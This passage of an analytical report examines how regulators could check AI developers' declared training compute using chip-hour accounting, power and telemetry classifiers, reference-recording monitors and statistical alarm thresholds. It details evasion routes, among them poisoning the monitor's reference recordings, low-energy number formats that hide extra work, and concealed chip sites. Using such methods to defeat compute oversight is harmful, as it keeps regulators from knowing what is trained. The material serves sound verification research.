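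The ceiling can also show that a declaration is false, but only when the declared total is too high for the declared machines. Suppose a developer declares 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the training budget of Llama 3.1 405B, and says it used 4,000 H100s for 50 days. Those chips could have performed at most 3.4 × 10^25 operations, so at least one of the developer's figures is false. This test can't catch an underreport, because a smaller total always fits under the ceiling. To catch one, the inspector has to find out what the chips were doing during the time that the declared training doesn't account for.

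### Accounting for the chip-hours

Baker and colleagues describe a method they call compute accounting. The inspector subtracts the chip-hours that verified jobs needed from the chip-hours available, then checks whether the remainder is enough for a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the same idea from the operator's side. The operator keeps a register of what the data centre's chips did, lets the inspector check it, and then shows that too few unverified chip-hours are left for a violation.

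Electricity meters on the servers can show when the chips were active, so the inspector can leave out idle time. Re-execution confirms the declared jobs and the number of operations in each. The inspector then converts those operations into hours:

hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation)

The achievable utilisation is the best a competent operator could have managed on that job, which may be higher than the operator reports. If the inspector accepted the reported figure, an operator could run a job efficiently, claim it ran slowly, and use the spare hours for something else. Baker and colleagues note that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They suggest estimating it from results on similar jobs and clusters, or from a theoretical model of how the job runs on the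 hardware.

Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and the inspector examines a period of 90 days. That is 21.6 million chip-hours, and the meters show that the chips were idle for 10% of them, leaving 19.4 million. The developer declares a training run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and other work of 2.2 × 10^25, all in 16-bit format. Re-execution confirms that all of it took place. The remainder still depends on the utilisation that the inspector considers achievable:

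| Achievable utilisation | Hours accounted for | Hours remaining | FLOP the remainder could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 18.7 million | 0.7 million | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 16.9 million | 2.6 million | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 60% | 14.0 million | 5.4 million | 1.15 × 10^25 |

At 45%, the training run would stay below the EU's threshold even if all the remaining compute were part of it. At 50%, the run's total could be as high as 1.26 × 10^25. At 60%, the remainder would be enough for a second run above the threshold. If the undeclared work used 8-bit arithmetic, the remainder could hold about twice as much, so the training run could exceed the threshold even at 45%.

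An honest developer could have produced the same records. If it did only the declared work, its utilisation was 43%, which is ordinary for training. An inspector who assumed 60% would find 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours that were due only to inefficiency. Baker and colleagues propose reducing such false alarms by assuming a utilisation that operators can reach in practice and giving them technical help to reach it. Between rival governments, that help would mean handing over technology.

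Baker and colleagues describe two other versions of the method. One estimates the operations from power readings and limits how much repeated work the developer may claim, so it leaves the same wide margin for hidden computation as power readings do. The other counts the hours in which a chip's power use or data traffic matched the pattern expected from a verified job. An operator might defeat this by running a job in fewer hours while preserving its pattern, but nobody has established whether that is possible.

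Accounting also gives a dishonest developer a reason to exaggerate. Every operation it declares as harmless accounts for chip-hours that the inspector would otherwise question. It could claim to have run a job more often than it did, or submit code containing calculations that the chips never performed. It could also claim to have run a large model when it had predicted the model's answers using less compute. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicate jobs, examine the code for unused calculations and require the model's intermediate results as well as its answers. They expect the unused calculations to be the hardest to deal with.

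### How the remainder differs from MUF

The remainder resembles "material unaccounted for" (MUF) in nuclear inspections. Both are calculated by subtracting what someone has accounted for from what should be there. Chip-hours can be balanced in this way because every chip has exactly 24 of them a day, whether it is busy or idle.

However, at an honest plant with no losses, MUF differs from zero only because of measurement error. The remainder is zero only if the inspector's assumed utilisation happens to match the operator's actual utilisation. If the assumption is too high, it is too high for every hour of that kind of job.

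The error also grows with the size of the site, just as the error in measuring a plutonium store grows with the amount of plutonium in it. In the example, each percentage point of utilisation corresponds to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. At a site ten times as large, two percentage points correspond to more FLOP than the EU's threshold.

Nobody can count last month's chip-hours again, as they could a store of plutonium, so the inspector needs evidence of the chips' activity collected at the time.

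The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would avoid this problem by requiring operators to switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. The unexplained hours would become idle hours, which a meter can confirm. A regulator enforcing a reporting threshold is unlikely to get this power over ordinary companies, so it would have to show how the chips were used during the unexplained hours.

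### Was the rest training?

An unexplained chip-hour isn't evidence of training. Developers also use their chips for inference (running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions), and some sites use theirs to simulate the weather or design drugs. Common sense can rule out some explanations. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. For more plausible explanations, the inspector needs a way to recognise training from outside.

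Gargiulo and Kulp obtained their 97% accuracy from 930 five-second recordings of the current drawn by one H200. The chip ran 17 open language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI tasks. Their program first separated AI work from other work, then separated training from inference. They tested it on models that were new to it. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief drop in current when the chip updates the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step. Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a real run could miss the drop if updates were less frequent.

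Readings from the chip itself can do about as well. Rahman and Tajdari (2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) took nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine types of GPU, using up to eight chips at a time. Their program distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It detected about 99% of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. When they fitted it only to data from one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, accuracy stayed above 90%.

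This method is better suited to a cloud company monitoring its customers than to a regulator monitoring Google or Meta, because an operator can falsify the readings from its own chips.

A smaller study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, used a single GPU and trained a program only on power readings from a chip training Llama models. The program classed training runs for Qwen, another family of language models, as similar to those readings, and classed inference and the training of an image classifier as clearly different. BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary between the two.

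For a whole data centre, the evidence comes from simulation. The chips in a large training run compute and exchange results in step, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that inference lacks. The rhythm of a real run drifts, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency loses track of it. Kimpson and colleagues wrote a program that follows the drift. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1% of recordings from sites running inference. It needs only two measurements a second, which an ordinary power meter could provide.

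The simulated sites were fairly simple, with one job taking 90% of the variable power and eight small jobs sharing the rest. Kimpson and colleagues also had to invent the pattern for inference, because the earlier model they built on didn't have one. If a real site behaved the same way, a false alarm rate of 1% per reading would produce about three false alarms a day, unless the inspector combined readings over a longer period.

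Disguising training as other work lowers the scores of some of these methods.

The published accuracies are also a poor guide to accuracy at an individual site, because they depend on the mix of jobs in the test. Suppose an honest developer spends 10 million chip-hours on inference, and a program misclassifies 3% of them as training. Those 300,000 hours could amount to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation. This is small next to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the misclassified share could be much larger for a developer whose workload is hard to classify.

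Even a perfect classifier would count hours of training, not operations. In the accounting example, suppose it found that 6 million of the 19.4 million active hours were training. The ceiling for the training run would fall from 6.9 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit format. The declared 8 × 10^24 would then imply a utilisation of 37%, while a true total of 1.1 × 10^25 would imply 51%. Both rates are equally ordinary, so the inspector still couldn't tell which side of the threshold the run was on.

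A classifier would also miss the compute used to generate private synthetic data, because generating it is inference, yet this compute counts towards the EU's cumulative total. Baker and colleagues expect synthetic data to take up a growing share of training compute, and consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they discuss.

### Comparing the chips with a recording of declared work

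Kimpson instead tested whether a chip was doing what its operator had declared. The inspector records the chip's supply current while it does the declared work. Later, a program compares the chip's current with those recordings and raises an alarm if the current looks different. The program doesn't need examples of training, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training.

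The test used one H200 and a small language model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The program scored each five-second stretch by how much it differed from the declared work, and raised an alarm when three of five successive, overlapping stretches scored too high. On the test day, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of training into the declared inference, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The recording cut four short. The program detected all the other 188, typically three seconds after the training began, although in 47 cases an alarm was already active.

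The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Nearly all of that time was idle, and only about half an hour was text generation, so the false alarm rate for a busy chip is still very uncertain. A rate that is acceptable for one chip may also be unworkable for a large site. If 10,000 chips each triggered one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the inspector would receive more than 1,000 an hour.

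An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared but ordinary non-AI work, the program was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. This suits accounting quite well, since the operator has to explain every chip-hour anyway.

The check works less well for an underreported training run. The declared work is training, so the recordings would have to include training, and extra hours of the same training would look normal. The inspector could still use the check on chips that the operator says it never uses for training, which would stop the operator from moving part of the run to those chips.

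### When the reference recording is wrong

The recordings are the obvious target for an attack, because the operator controls the chip while the inspector makes them. They can also be incomplete by accident. Kimpson divides them into two sets, using the first to teach the program what declared work looks like and the second to set the alarm threshold. The threshold is the score that 5% of the stretches of recording in the second set exceed.

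If a kind of declared work is missing from both sets, the program treats it as suspicious. When the recordings contained only text generation, the program was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. This makes the monitor useless, but the inspector can see that something is wrong.

The failure is harder to notice if the missing work appears in the second set but not the first. Kimpson left idle time out of the first set and kept it in the second. The program gave the unfamiliar idle time high scores, which raised the alarm threshold so far that training fell below it too. The program missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so to the inspector it seemed to be working perfectly.

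An operator could cause the same failure deliberately by running some training while the inspector records. Training in the first set makes the program treat training as normal, and training in the second set raises the threshold. The threshold is set so that 5% of the stretches in the second set exceed it, so once training makes up just 5% of that set, the threshold falls among the scores for training. Adding 18 stretches of training to 340 honest ones cut the detection of one kind of hidden run to zero. False declarations do similar damage to nuclear inspectors' error estimates.

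Kimpson proposes that inspectors witness the recordings and make sure the operator can't train during them. They should also record on several days, because a monitor that relied on recordings from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Finally, they should test the monitor on work they know to be training. This test would have exposed the incomplete reference, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training when using it. But it would not have exposed the 18 added stretches, because the monitor still flagged nearly all ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The test has to use training that resembles the declared work about as closely as a hidden run would, and an inspector may not know what that looks like.

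### Chips missing from the count

Ceilings, accounting and classification apply only to chips the inspector knows about. Inside an inspected building, mistakes in the count matter little. If 500 chips are missing from a list of 10,000, the ceiling is about 5% too low, which is small compared with the uncertainty about utilisation. Chips at unlisted sites are a bigger problem, because a developer could do part of a declared run there and declare only the operations performed at the listed site.

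Inspections can't find those chips unless someone knows where to look, so estimates of the total stock start from production and sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

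A million chips is about 5% of the total, which would be a respectable result for a first inventory. But 1% of them, or 10,000 chips, could perform 10^25 operations in a month if they were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

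An inspector can roughly estimate the number of chips in a known building from its power draw, by working backwards through the power formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. For a building that draws 10 MW at full load, Epoch AI's factors give about 6,900 H100s, and other published factors for servers and cooling give between 5,000 and 8,700. The inspector also has to know what kind of chip is inside. When Epoch AI knows only a site's power, it sometimes estimates the site's computing speed from the efficiency of the chips the site most likely uses, and marks the entry as less certain.

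Better chip records would help more than better calculations. A chip register could record new chips at the factory, since fewer than two dozen facilities made advanced chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Existing chips are harder to register. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that governments would need a census based on chipmakers' records, and suggests that it could reduce untracked computing power to roughly what ordinary consumer chips already provide. Nobody has carried out such a census, so this is untested.

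The last resort is to look for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how a data centre's appearance changes with its size, and their results are more worrying when set beside the time each site would need to reach the EU's threshold at 40% utilisation:

| H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 1 month |
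| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The 10 MW limit rests on that test alone. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test didn't include sites that anyone had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors couldn't fully rule out concealed sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. Electricity records can't reliably identify data centres either, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a steady 10 MW.

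A developer could also split undeclared work between the unexplained hours at its declared site and a few chips elsewhere, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by making each test able to detect half the violation that the rule targets, which would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP for the EU's threshold. The remainder in the accounting example was already close to that at 50% utilisation, and 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could do that much computation in about five months.

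## How large an underreport could go unnoticed?

A developer that declares 10^25 FLOP would have to use about 1.6 × 10^25 before an inspector with a well-calibrated power meter could expect to catch it 19 times out of 20. An inspector with only the developer's records could expect the same detection rate only if the true total were about three times the declared one. Both figures assume that the developer falsifies the total but runs its chips normally. If it also changes how the chips run, it could hide more. These thresholds, and the others below, are new calculations from published error figures, not results from real inspections.

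### From measurement error to a floor

With the log-ratio test set for 5% false alarms and 95% detection, the smallest ratio of true to declared compute that the inspector can reliably catch is

floor = e^(3.29σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the log ratio between two honest figures, so 0.10 means about 10%.

| σ | Inspector's estimate must exceed the declaration by | Floor (true ÷ declared) | Share of the run hidden at the floor |
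|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 1.18 | 15% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 1.39 | 28% |
| 0.15 | 28% | 1.64 | 39% |
| 0.20 | 39% | 1.93 | 48% |
| 0.30 | 64% | 2.7 | 63% |
| 0.35 | 78% | 3.2 | 68% |

Doubling σ squares the floor, so moderate errors soon become serious.

The best estimator in the V100 power test had a median error of 10.4%. If the errors are normally distributed, half of them lie within 0.67 standard deviations, which gives a σ of about 0.15 and a floor of 1.64. This floor accounts only for the inspector's error. If honest declarations also vary by 5%, it rises to about 1.7.

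Estimates from records have a higher floor. Erben and colleagues cite a finding that the hardware-based and parameter-based methods differ by a factor of two at most. If that factor marks the 95% range, σ is about 0.35 and the floor is 3.2. Across their own 23 models, the methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which suggests a slightly larger σ of about 0.42 and a floor of 4.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines*, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Their declarations will have to rest on records alone, because nobody can now meter those training runs.

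Even a floor of 3.2 is far lower than that of the tenfold rule proposed by Erben and colleagues. If σ is 0.35, a developer would have to use about 18 times its declared compute for that rule to flag it 95% of the time.

### Evidence from 608 training jobs

The best available evidence on how much honest estimates differ comes from Nvidia. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares two utilisation figures for 608 training jobs on H100s. One comes from the training software, which calculates the model operations from a formula, much as a developer would for a declaration. The other comes from counters on the chips, which record how often the matrix-multiplication circuits are busy and how fast the clock is running. Both figures cover the same chips and hours, so their ratio is also the ratio between two estimates of compute.

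Both methods gave an average utilisation of about 25%, but on a typical job they differed by 6.2 percentage points, or a quarter of the average. This suggests a σ of about 0.31 and a floor of 2.8, although the conversion is rough because utilisation varied a lot between jobs.

Agreement was much better on large jobs, which matter most to a regulator. For jobs on 768 chips or more, the average gap was roughly 9% of the reported utilisation. That would put σ at about 0.12 and the floor at about 1.5. This floor also assumes that the operator has not falsified the counters, which it is able to do.

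Large gaps were more common than a bell curve would predict. With an average gap of 6.2 points, a bell curve would put about 1% of jobs more than 20 points apart, but 6.7% were. Many of the large gaps occurred because software applied the wrong formula to an unusual model design. An inspector who assumed a bell curve when setting the alarm threshold could therefore misjudge how often honest developers would exceed it.

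Tests on simple jobs would have missed most of this gap. When Pedersen and colleagues ran single 16-bit multiplications of known size on an H100, the counters were off by 1.9 points on average, less than a third of the gap on real training jobs.

### A developer just over the threshold

Suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declares just under 10^25, to stay below the EU's threshold. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the inspector needs

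σ = ln(1.5) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.12

The V100 estimator, with a σ of 0.15, narrowly misses this standard but would still catch the developer about 85% of the time. That may be enough to deter a company with a lot to lose. With a σ of 0.35, the chance of detection falls to 31%.

The required precision depends on how far over the threshold the developer went:

| True total, if the developer declares 10^25 | Largest σ that gives 95% detection |
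|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 0.12 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 0.21 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 0.33 |

The same values of σ apply to California's threshold, with every total ten times larger.

The inspector can also compare the estimate directly with the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which removes the developer's error from the test. This matters when the declaration is far too low. If a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 5 × 10^24, the ratio is 3, and the paired test will almost certainly show that the declaration is false. To show that the run crossed the threshold, an inspector with a σ of 0.15 needs an estimate above 1.28 × 10^25, which the inspector would get about 85% of the time. In some cases, then, the regulator would know that the developer had misreported but not whether the extra duties applied.

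### What averaging can achieve

Suppose the comparison has a random error of 10% and a systematic error of 10%, and the inspector averages the log ratios for several runs by the same developer.

| Runs averaged | Floor with random error only | Floor with both errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.39 |

Going from one run to four lowers the floor from 1.59 to 1.44, and no number of further runs will bring it below 1.39.

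The modest gain from averaging four runs depends on the developer understating all of them by the same ratio. If it falsifies only one, the three accurately reported runs dilute the evidence, and the average detects the understatement only when that run's true total is at least 4.4 times its declared total. Testing the four runs separately, with stricter alarm thresholds to keep the overall false alarm probability at 5%, would catch the false report when the true total is about 1.7 times the declared one. The inspector should therefore use both kinds of test, as nuclear inspectors do.

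Averaging repeated runs may also remove less error than the example assumes. In the Nvidia study, the two figures differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points across nine jobs on 5,888 chips, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Similar jobs seem to repeat nearly the same error, so an inspector would learn little more from nine of them than from one.

Adding meters within a cluster has the same limit. Suppose each chip's reading has an independent error of about 6%, while a mistaken figure for energy per operation shifts every reading by 10%. The floor is 1.47 with one meter and 1.39 with meters on either 100 or 10,000 chips. If all 10,000 chips were doing the same work, metering 100 chosen at random would be enough for precision. Metering the rest still matters because the operator could otherwise move undeclared work onto them.

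### Combining different instruments

A second instrument helps if its errors have different causes. Suppose the inspector has one estimate from energy and another from hardware logs, each with a σ of 0.15. If the errors are independent, averaging the two estimates reduces σ to 0.106 and lowers the floor from 1.64 to 1.42.

A less precise estimate should get less weight. If the second estimate has a σ of 0.35, a simple average raises the floor to 1.87, which is worse than using the first estimate alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a floor of 1.57, which is slightly better than using the first alone.

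Shared errors remove much of the benefit of averaging two meters. Even if the meters are on different racks, when the inspector calibrates both with the same test job, any difference between that job and the real run affects both. Suppose each meter's σ of 0.15 consists of a shared error of 0.12 and a separate error of 0.09. Averaging the two readings lowers the floor only to 1.56.

Shared errors can also make an inspector overconfident. The two meters would agree quite closely, because their disagreement reflects only the separate errors. An inspector who estimated σ from that disagreement would calculate a floor of 1.23 and set the alarm far too low, so a test meant to flag 5% of honest developers would flag about 22%. To detect this problem, the inspector needs a reference job that resembles the real run or an instrument that doesn't rely on the same conversion, because comparing the two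 meters can't reveal it.

The developer's own error is shared too, since the inspector compares every instrument with the same declaration. If honest declarations vary by 5%, the floor can't go below 1.18, however good the instruments are.

### A developer that changes how its chips run

If a developer makes each operation use 20% less energy than the inspector assumes, the floor for a power-based estimate rises from 1.64 to 1.64 ÷ 0.8 = 2.05. A saving of this size is realistic, since Braga and colleagues cut the energy of a training run by 22% just by slowing the clock. In the V100 test, the most successful attempt to mislead the estimator made its estimate 41% too low, which would raise the floor to 2.8.

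The hidden fraction, β, accounts for the worst combination of such tricks. For example, 16,384 A100s running for 90 days have a capacity of about 4 × 10^25 16-bit operations. Kimpson and colleagues measured β on single chips and have not extended it to a whole site, so the following figures apply only if the single-chip result scales up, which is unproven.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | β | Most operations that could be hidden | Possible true total if the developer declares 10^25 |
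|---|---|---|---|
| Declared number format | 1.16 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Also the clock speed, data location and energy use of the re-executed work | 0.34 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Also that hidden work resembles the measured transformer blocks and that overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The third column gives the worst case over all levels of declared work. The last column is more relevant to the EU's threshold, because 10^25 FLOP of declared work uses only a quarter of this cluster's capacity and so can hide less undeclared work. Even so, if the inspector had confirmed only the number format, a developer could declare 10^25 FLOP and use more than four times as much.

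A detection floor and a hidden fraction can't be compared directly, even when both are ratios. An underreport may be detected below the floor or missed above it. The hidden fraction applies to a developer that knows the alarm rule and stays within it.

The worst case may also be impossible to achieve fully, but Kimpson and colleagues showed that much of it is practical. They ran pairs of jobs on an A100 that used the same total energy. The honest job did its declared work on numbers that take a lot of energy to multiply. The dishonest job did the same amount of declared work on numbers that take less energy, and used the energy saved for hidden 8-bit operations. In the largest case, the declared work used 21.6% of the chip's capacity and the hidden work another 41%. On the example cluster, this would mean declaring 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP while using 2.5 × 10^25.

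This attack is easier in a laboratory than in a training run, where the developer needs to multiply particular numbers and can't simply choose ones that take little energy. It would also work only if the inspector relied on energy alone. Re-executing the declared work would reveal that its numbers take little energy to multiply, although the inspector would still need to know the clock speed.

### Which errors matter most

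We can roughly rank the errors by the floor each would produce on its own. Where the evidence is a range, we assume it covers 95% of cases.

| Source of error | Evidence | Floor if this were the only error |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown number format | 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules per operation | 15 |
| Assumed utilisation | 20% to 60% | 2.5 |
| Data values and location within 16-bit format | 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules per operation | 1.8 |
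| Calibration on ordinary training jobs | Median error of 10.4% | 1.6 |
| Server and cooling factors | 5.1 to 8.9 MW for the same building | 1.6 |
| Unknown amount of repeated work | Up to 1.33 times the model operations | 1.3 |
| Chip sensors that all err in the same direction | Up to 5% either way | 1.09 |
| Variation between repeated readings | About 1% | 1.03 |

Not all the rows apply to the same instrument. Utilisation affects an estimate from chip-hours, and the server and cooling factors affect one from a building meter. The calibration error includes some of the variation due to data values.

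The errors at the top come from not knowing what the chips were doing, while those at the bottom come from the instruments. Enskat and Wiesner saw the same pattern. Once they accounted for number format and batch size, their error in predicting power fell to about 1%, no larger than the difference between repeats of the same job, so better sensors could hardly have reduced it further. In the Nvidia study, reading the clock only once every 30 seconds for 50 minutes added at most 0.22 percentage points of uncertainty to a utilisation of about 55%.

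Because variances add, the largest errors dominate any combination. For a meter on a building, combining four of the errors in the table (calibration, server and cooling factors, repeated work and sensors) gives a σ of about 0.22 and a floor of 2.1. Perfect sensors would lower the floor by about 0.01. Calibrating at the rack, which removes the server and cooling factors, would lower it to about 1.8. If the developer also declared how much work it had repeated, and let the inspector check, the floor would fall to 1.7. Subtracting idle energy magnifies errors, which these figures don't include, so the true floor for the building's meter would be somewhat higher.

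Disagreement over what to count could have a larger effect than anything in the table except an unknown number format. For a model built from ten others, the two ways of counting differ by a factor of ten. A regulator can remove that difference by writing a clear rule, whereas the operator can keep changing the energy per operation.

### Adding a legal margin

The European Commission accepts estimates that are within 30% of the reported figure. If a regulator wants to show that a developer broke this standard, it isn't enough for the true total to exceed the declared one. It has to exceed it by more than 30%, so the margin multiplies the floor:

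floor with margin = 1.3 × e^(3.29σ)

At a σ of 0.15, the floor rises from 1.64 to 2.13. The developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 10^25 becomes much harder to catch, because only 13% of its total counts as excess. To catch it, the inspector would need a σ of about 0.04, well below anything the power tests have achieved on unfamiliar workloads.

The margin has less effect if the regulator treats it as describing honest error. Suppose 95% of honest declarations are within a factor of 1.3 of the truth. The developer's figure then has a σ of about 0.13, and combining this with the inspector's 0.15 gives a floor of 1.94. The guidelines give no such percentage, so this is only one possible reading.

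Comparing the estimate with the threshold avoids the problem, because the law's presumption of high-impact capabilities depends on the true total. A regulator could therefore require the extra duties without accusing the provider of careless reporting. A smaller margin for declarations near the threshold, or for totals calculated after training has finished, would also make smaller underreports detectable.

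### Choosing how often to raise a false alarm

A stricter alarm protects honest developers but lets more dishonest ones escape. The trade-off for the developer that used 1.5 times its declared compute looks like this if σ is 0.12:

| False alarm probability | Inspector's estimate must exceed the declaration by | Chance of catching the developer | Honest developers flagged, out of 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
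| 10% | 17% | 98% | 2 a year |
| 5% | 22% | 96% | 1 a year |
| 1% | 32% | 85% | 1 every 5 years |
| 0.1% | 45% | 61% | 1 every 50 years |

If one of 20 developers underreports by this much and the other 19 are honest, a 5% false-alarm rate will produce about one correct alarm and one false one, so about half of the alarms would be correct. At a 1% rate, about four in five would be correct.

Nuclear inspectors tend to use a false-alarm rate below 5%. Burr describes a version of the D test that, like the usual test of single items, raises an alarm only at three standard deviations. At a σ of 0.12, that rule would raise the floor from 1.48 at the 5% setting to 1.75.

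The right false alarm rate depends mainly on what happens after an alarm. If the regulator only asks for more records, a false alarm takes up some of a company's staff time, and 5% or even 10% may be reasonable. If an alarm led straight to a fine, the rate would need to be far lower. The regulator could also use two stages, with a second instrument checking only the declarations that the first one flags. If each has a σ of 0.12, independent errors and a 5% false alarm probability, an honest developer fails both once in 400 times. The dishonest one still fails both 92% of the time, compared with 72% for a single test with the same overall false alarm probability. Since nobody can measure the run again, the second instrument must have recorded it at the time, or the inspector must re-execute part of the work.

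For some checks, the exact alarm threshold hardly matters. Kimpson varied the share of declared recordings allowed above the threshold from 1% to 10%, and the monitor still detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with at most four false alarms in 8.8 hours of declared work. The threshold mattered little because training looked so different from the declared work. A 50% underreport is harder to distinguish, so regulators would have to set the allowed share more carefully when checking declared totals.

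They would also need enough past data to know what rate they had set. Suppose the inspector estimates σ at 0.12 from earlier honest pairs. With 50 comparable pairs, the true value is probably between 0.10 and 0.15, which puts the floor between 1.4 and 1.6. With only four pairs, the floor could be anywhere from 1.25 to more than 4. Burr adds that these ranges depend on the shape of the error distribution, which is also uncertain. The Nvidia jobs suggest that a bell curve is too optimistic, so a regulator would be wise to start with a strict alarm and adjust it as honest results accumulate.

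### What an alarm means

An alarm shows that two figures differ by more than honest error usually explains, but not why they differ. Pedersen and colleagues give an example in which nobody was cheating. A training job on 288 chips reported a utilisation of 54%, while the counters measured 26%. The software had used the wrong dimensions for part of the model and counted about three times as many operations as it should have. Once they corrected the error, the reported figure fell to 18%, so the counters now showed 39% more computation than the formula did. With a σ of 0.15, the corrected figure would have set off an alarm for underreporting, although the original, much less accurate figure would not have.

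In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls this kind of inconsistency between an operator's records and an inspector's observations a "discrepancy" and says that it may turn out to have an innocent cause. If the discrepancy involves a significant difference in the material balance, the agency classifies it as a possible anomaly, an unusual condition that might result from diversion. "Non-compliance" is a separate term for an actual violation of a safeguards agreement.

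The IAEA normally reports the results of an inspection to the country within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. If the country's explanations and the routine inspections don't give the agency enough information, it can request a special inspection to get access to more information or places.

An inquiry into training compute could follow a similar course. The regulator would first ask which operations the developer had counted, how much work the chips had repeated and which number formats they had used. If the answers didn't explain the gap, the inspector could check the sealed records from a second instrument and re-execute parts of the run. A gap that remained after these checks would be much stronger evidence of an underreport than the original alarm, particularly if it appeared in several instruments with unrelated errors.

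Some findings would justify an inquiry even if the totals matched. The IAEA's examples of possible anomalies include refusing inspectors access, tampering with their equipment, failing to follow agreed measurement standards and making significant changes to a plant without reporting them. Similar rules for data centres would let a regulator act on a broken seal or an unreported change to the chips' clock settings without proving that any computation was missing. This would be especially useful for underreports below the detection floor, which the totals alone are unlikely to reveal.
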